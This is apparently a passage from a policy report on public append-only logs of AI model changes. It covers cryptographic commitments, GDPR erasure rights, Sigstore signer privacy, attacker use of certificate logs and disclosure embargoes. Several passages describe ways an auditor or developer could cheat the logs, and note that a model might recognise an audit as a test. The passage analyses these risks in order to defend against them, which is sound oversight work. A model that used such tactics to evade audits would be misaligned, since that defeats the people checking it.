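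A developer can also commit to false data. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their digests prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". The best safeguard is for someone else to see the data before the developer commits to it. The auditor can sign the commitment to its own results, as in entry 6, and secure hardware can sign commitments to data that no outsider may see.

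A developer could also cheat by committing to several versions and opening only the convenient one. To appear to have predicted a test score, it could log a commitment to each of the 1,001 possible scores and open only the right one. For a yes-or-no question, two commitments would be enough. To prevent this, each commitment should specify its subject and field, the log should accept only one commitment per subject and field, and the developer should have to open every commitment by its deadline, including those it has replaced.

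Anthropic's ledger lacks that last rule. If Anthropic edits a finding before revealing it, the finding gets a new digest and the ledger marks the old entry as withdrawn. The old entry then shows only its digest and date, so outsiders cannot tell whether the edit fixed a spelling mistake or changed the claim. Anthropic could let them check by publishing both records once the time for repairs has passed.

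## Privacy and security costs of a permanent public record

Model A's log contains no names, but readers can identify at least one person from it. Entry 5 records that the head of product safety approved the new system prompt on 6 April 2026. Only one person held that job on that day, and a careers website would probably supply the name. If the prompt later harmed somebody, angry strangers could trace the approval to that person through a record that nobody can delete.

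### People who can end up in a log

A log records the engineers who sign or approve its entries. Even under a pseudonym, a series of signatures shows which products an engineer works on and at what hours.

Auditors appear in the reports they write, as do red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Some records identify contributors on purpose. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes an append-only ledger of what members of the public contribute to AI systems, such as prompts, ratings and reports of harm. The ledger has to record who took part and on what terms, partly so that contributors can claim payment when others reuse their work. One workshop behind the design had 29 participants, who wrote 440 prompts. In a group that small, the other 28 could work out who wrote a prompt that mentions a wheelchair.

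A log entry can put a whistleblower at risk even if it contains no information about them. Suppose Model A's developer logged a cryptographic commitment to an internal safety complaint an hour after a meeting of six people. Managers could guess from the time alone who had complained. Such complaints should go to the regulator, which could log one commitment a month covering all of them.

Users appear in the public record when auditors build tests from real conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a transcript may also describe a patient, a child or a former husband who never used Model A.

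### Correction and erasure under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in many circumstances, to have their data erased. It makes exceptions, for example when another law requires a company to keep the records. Both rights conflict with an append-only log whenever an entry contains personal data.

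The closest official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The EDPB published a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026, with few changes beyond terminology. The GDPR applies to personal data in any kind of log, and most of the advice applies to Model A's log even though it is not a blockchain. Parts of the guidelines do not cover blockchains that a single organisation controls.

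The EDPB says that a company cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting personal data, and cannot assume that it may keep the data for as long as the chain exists. Relying on an engineer's consent does not solve the problem, because the company has to delete or anonymise the data if the engineer withdraws consent.

Correcting an entry is easier than erasing it. The EDPB accepts that a later record cancelling an earlier one can sometimes satisfy the right to correction. That would be enough for a misspelled job title. But if an entry wrongly accused an engineer of switching off a safety filter, a later correction would leave the accusation public, and the engineer might be entitled to have it erased.

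### When a digest is still personal data

Privacy law may apply even after a name or transcript is replaced with its digest, depending on whether anyone can still connect the digest with a person.

| In the log | Outside the log | Can anyone still connect it with a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsalted digest of a phone number | Nothing needed | Yes, by testing guesses |
| Encrypted data | Key still exists | Yes, anyone with the key |
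| Encrypted data | Every copy of the key deleted | Not until somebody breaks the encryption |
| Salted digest | Data and salt still exist | Yes, anyone with both |
| Salted digest | Every copy of the data and salt deleted | Not while the hash function remains secure |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | Every copy of the data and salt deleted | No, even with unlimited computing power |

An attacker can recover a phone number from its unsalted digest by guessing, just as with a test score, and the EDPB considers unsalted digests generally inadequate for personal data on a public blockchain. It also treats a salted digest as personal data, but accepts that the digest should no longer be linkable to anyone once the salt is gone. Encrypted data is a worse choice for a permanent log because it contains the whole message, and somebody may eventually break the encryption.

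A commitment is *perfectly hiding* if it is equally compatible with every possible value. An ordinary salted digest can come very close to this if the salt is long enough. With a 32-byte digest and a 32-byte salt, each wrong guess has on average one salt that would produce the same digest, but about 37% of wrong guesses have none, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could rule those out. With a 64-byte salt, every guess has about 2^256 matching salts, so even that attacker would learn almost nothing. The extra 32 bytes are worth adding for data about people that will stay in a log indefinitely.

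The EDPB's advice is not entirely consistent, because it recommends commitments and keyed digests for proving that data existed but elsewhere advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) also says it rejected requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. A developer should therefore use commitments to personal data only where the log needs them, and be able to delete everything needed to interpret them.

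The same data can also be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, according to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which follow a ruling by the EU's highest court. On that view, a salted digest might be personal data for the auditor who keeps the salt and anonymous for a reader who has no realistic way to get it. The board issued the draft for consultation on the day it finished the blockchain guidelines, which do not draw this distinction for salted digests, so it is safer to treat a digest as personal data as long as anybody has the salt. A proposed reform of the GDPR would write parts of the ruling into the definition of personal data, but the board opposed it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*.

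Removing names from a transcript does not make it safe to publish. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. A rare illness, an occupation and a small town could together identify a user of Model A in the same way. Its draft also cites a case in which the court judged a press release by what investigative journalists could find out. Anyone can read a public log, including journalists. Identification usually gets easier as more information becomes available, so a transcript that is anonymous in 2026 may not be in 2036. The publisher could then take it down from an ordinary website, but not from an append-only log.

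### Signers' addresses in Sigstore

Sigstore, the public signing service, publishes many signers' email addresses by default. Its certificates contain the address of the account the signer used to log in, and both the certificate and the signature go into public logs. A post on Sigstore's blog from about 2022 warns that this exposes an address even if its owner has hidden it on GitHub.

Anyone can then search for the address. *Chainguard contributes Rekor Search project to Sigstore* (Wadhwa) presents a web page for this, and a search for Wadhwa's own address returned 742 entries. Sigstore's documentation page *Rekor* describes the signature log as immutable. Even if an address could be removed from the log, it would remain in copies. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) introduces a public copy of the whole log that researchers can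 easily query.

Signers can already keep their identities out of the public log, but each option has a drawback. They can use an ordinary key with no name attached, but then they have to look after the key and tell people which one is theirs. They can register a Google account under a pseudonym, but Google can still connect the account with them, and the pseudonym may break Google's terms. A company can run a private copy of Sigstore, but it loses the outsiders who monitor the public one.

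Merrill (2023), in *Speranza*, proposes letting signers prove that they are authorised without saying who they are. The site that distributes the software publishes a commitment to the identity of each package's authorised signer. When the signer logs in, the certificate authority issues a certificate for a new commitment to the same identity. The signer then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the two commitments match. One standard way to build such a proof uses commitments of this form:

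```
authorised signer:  C1 = g^a · h^r1
certificate:        C2 = g^a · h^r2
quotient:           C1 / C2 = h^(r1 − r2)
```

Here a is a number computed from the signer's identity, r1 and r2 are secret random numbers, and g and h are public values with no known relation between them. If both commitments contain the same identity, dividing one by the other cancels it, and the signer can prove knowledge of r1 − r2 without revealing its value. If the identities differ, a power of g remains and the signer cannot produce this proof. Merrill built a prototype and judged the method practical for the largest software repositories.

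However, hiding identities weakens a useful check. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that alerts developers when someone signs with their identity. If a thief took over a developer's account and the log hid the identity, the developer couldn't search for it by name. Some users also want to see names, including one interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), who liked being able to say that a particular GitHub account had signed a file. Private signing has also been slow to reach other systems. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026), which describes a similar signing service, leaves it to future work.

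A log of AI changes can mostly avoid the problem, because organisations rather than individual employees can sign the entries. The developer's deployment software submits and signs entry 5. The developer can keep the approver's identity in its own records and put a salted commitment to it in the log. If a court later asks who approved the prompt, the developer can open the commitment for the court without making the person's identity public.

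### Keeping personal data outside the log

The same rule works for transcripts: keep personal data outside the log, put only a salted commitment in the log, and delete the data and salt when the law requires it. Suppose some of the 500 requests in entry 6, the outside audit, came from real conversations. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Encrypt each transcript with its own key and store it on the auditor's own systems.
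2. Make one salted commitment to the text of each transcript and another to its grade (harmful or harmless).
3. Combine the 1,000 commitments into one digest and log that digest.
4. When a user is entitled to erasure, delete that transcript and its salt, and make sure that everyone else with a copy does the same.

Separate keys make deletion more reliable, because old backups may contain encrypted copies that are hard to find. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, at least until somebody breaks the encryption. An escrow company that holds spare keys or salts has to delete them too.

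After a transcript is deleted, a second auditor could still confirm that 25 of the 500 grades were "harmful", but could not judge whether that transcript deserved its grade. If text and grade shared one commitment, deleting the text would mean losing the grade too. Suppose the auditor deleted ten transcripts and their grades, and 23 of the remaining 490 were graded harmful. The original failure rate could be anywhere from 23 to 33 out of 500, or 4.6% to 6.6%. The EDPB describes the same loss on blockchains, saying that after erasure a record has no meaning of its own and serves only to keep the checks on other records working.

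A dishonest auditor could also invent erasure requests to remove badly graded transcripts. The auditor should therefore log each deletion with the transcript's position and the legal reason, but no name, and the regulator should confirm that the request exists. Monitors can also look for patterns in the deletions. If there were five deletions, all would fall among the 25 harmful transcripts by chance only about once in five million times. Such a pattern might still be innocent, since people whose conversations went badly may be the most eager to erase them.

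The surest protection is to use no real conversations. Auditors can write the requests themselves, or rewrite real ones with different names, places and circumstances. This makes the test less realistic, and the model may be more likely to recognise it as a test. For most audits, careful rewriting is worth that risk because it removes most of the personal data at the start, leaving less to delete later.

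Somebody will eventually put a name in a public entry by mistake. The operator can then stop showing the entry's text and keep only its digest in the Merkle tree. Every other proof still works because the tree needs only the digest, as the post on Sigstore's blog explains. The post suggests that monitors check that each removal follows a genuine request and a waiting period, so that attackers cannot use removals to hide their actions. The entry also needs its own salt, or readers could guess the missing name. Removing the text does not delete copies that others have already made.

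### What attackers do with certificate logs

Certificate Transparency provides the best evidence on how attackers use an open log, because every certificate in its logs reveals a web address. Scheitle and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, created 11 addresses with random, unguessable names and revealed them only through the logs. Somebody looked up each address between 73 seconds and about three minutes after it appeared. Connections to the websites began after 59 minutes. One machine probed 30 network ports, probably to find a way in.

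*Uninvited Guests* (Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 4,657 certificates over ten weeks in 2021 and 2022. The first visit came after 5.9 minutes on average, and after 12 seconds in the fastest case. In total, 31,898 IP addresses sent 1.5 million requests. Fewer than 2% of the visitors were also among the bots that scan the internet by IP address, so the logs attracted a largely separate group of visitors.

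Many of these visitors were probably harmless. The largest group visited only names that resembled well-known brands, as companies searching for fraudulent websites would. But Kondracki and colleagues also found 105 malicious campaigns, which tried to steal data, identify software or exploit weaknesses. Some visitors went on to try to log in to other services on the machine. More than twice as many network addresses did this after visiting names that suggested common web software as after visiting names that resembled brands.

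Names in certificates can also help outsiders find other machines. Scheitle and colleagues used naming patterns from the logs to guess further addresses, then discarded results from servers that answer to any name. This left 18.8 million working addresses, only 1.1 million of which were in an existing public list. A name can disclose a customer, an unannounced product or a test system that its owner meant to keep secret. *SoK* points out that Certificate Transparency has no mechanism for removing such names.

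These studies measured attention and attempted attacks. They did not measure successful break-ins, because the researchers' machines never let anyone log in, and they did not measure how many attacks would have happened without the logs. Public logs also help defenders. Scheitle and colleagues found more than 126,000 potential phishing addresses in the same data, about half of them imitating Apple.

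### What a log of AI changes could give away

None of this evidence measures harm from a log of AI changes, so the following risks are conjecture. Attackers and rivals could read such a log as quickly as they read certificate logs, and its entries might help them.

| What an entry shows | How somebody might use it | Could they learn it by testing the model? | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security fix has reached only some users | Attack the others | Yes, with accounts in both groups | Describe the fix only when everyone has it |
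| The developer has loosened a filter | Retry requests it used to block | Yes, by sending them again | Publish the direction of the change and withhold the values |
| New versions are in tests with users | Predict a launch and hurry out a competing product | Only if they happen to be in the test | Use neutral names for test versions |
| The weights have a new number format | Estimate running costs or likely hardware | Partly, from speed and price | None, because users need to know that old tests may no longer apply |
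| A search tool has a new supplier | Attack the supplier or approach it with a rival offer | Sometimes, from the results | Name the tool's function publicly and the supplier only to auditors |

The comparison with certificates probably overstates the first two risks. A certificate log can reveal a machine that attackers did not know existed, perhaps before its owner has finished securing it. Model A is a public product that attackers can already find and test. They could learn from the log when to look, but that would help them much less than discovering a new target.

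The risks to trade secrets may be more serious, because this information is harder to learn by testing the model. A list of the files in a model's folder could suggest the model's size, and a series of routing changes could show that a developer is replacing an expensive model with several cheaper ones. The developer can limit this by logging one digest for the whole folder and giving the file list only to auditors. However, competitors can still see whatever the log shows users, such as that Model A changed four times in six weeks.

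### Whom secrecy protects

Keeping these changes secret also protects the developer from scrutiny by its users, though developers may argue that the risk of attack is reason enough for secrecy. If nobody outside the company knew that Model A's filter had become looser on 12 March, customers could not object, and victims could not connect a harmful answer with the change.

Attackers would often learn that a filter had been loosened even without a public log. An attacker whose request was blocked can resend it every hour and would notice a looser filter almost at once. It is harder for a customer to tell whether the filter has changed in general. If the share of borderline requests it lets through rose from 40% to 50%, the customer would need about 400 tests before the change and 400 after it to be fairly sure. Few customers would have run the first 400 without knowing that a change was coming.

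Developers have some reason to worry that a public log helps attackers. Reading a log is free and leaves no trace, whereas repeated testing costs money and may lead the developer to close the attacker's account. A log also lets one attacker follow dozens of services at once. These risks justify withholding precise values and briefly delaying disclosure of security fixes, but not hiding that a change took place.

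### How long to delay publication

Delaying publication of a detail is useful if the danger of publishing it will pass. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to set a fixed maximum delay and have an independent reviewer examine anything withheld under an embargo. This advice suits AI logs well.

The limit on delaying disclosure of a weakness should depend on how long a repair takes to reach users. Since bots visit new web addresses within minutes, a developer should assume attackers will read a description of the weakness as soon as it appears. OpenAI needed about a day to return ChatGPT users to the earlier GPT-4o, so a weakness that a developer can fix on its own servers may justify only a few days' delay. A repair that requires an app update may take up to three months to reach every phone.

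Apple's 90-day limit for its server software would be far too long for ordinary changes to a model. Model A's eight entries cover 51 days. If the developer withheld every detail for 90 days, the first details would appear on 31 May, more than five weeks after the last entry. Users would not see the new prompt of 7 April until 6 July, 75 days after the developer had withdrawn it. A reasonable limit would be two weeks for the sensitive details of ordinary changes and up to 90 days for unrepaired weaknesses.

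Sometimes a developer is not allowed to publish a detail. Suppose a chipmaker privately warns its customers of a flaw and forbids them to discuss it until 1 June. The developer of Model A repairs its servers on 10 May and logs the digest of the new software. A reviewer compares the old and new versions and signs an entry stating that the only difference is a security repair. On 1 June the developer publishes the software, and anyone can check whether the reviewer was right.

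That later check makes the reviewer credible. The developer pays the reviewer and may choose what to show, but a reviewer who knows that others will see the software within weeks has good reason to be careful. If the embargo never ended, users would have to rely on a company they did not choose. Even honest reviewers miss things, and the two that examined WhatsApp's system disagreed about how serious a similar weakness was. The entry should therefore name the reviewer and give the date the embargo ends, and any extension should need a new review. Developers should appoint the reviewer in advance so that an emergency repair does not wait for a contract. An urgent repair can go live first, with the review following within days.

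Delaying publication does not help with personal data. Disclosing a user's medical history or an engineer's name may do as much harm in ten years as it would today, so the developer should never schedule such data for release.

Somebody also has to check the details when they are eventually published. Hess and colleagues stress the need for public software that automatically collects, verifies and archives whatever Meta releases. For Model A, a monitor could run a program that tracks promised publication dates, downloads each item on the day, compares it with the logged digest and raises an alarm if it is late or doesn't match.
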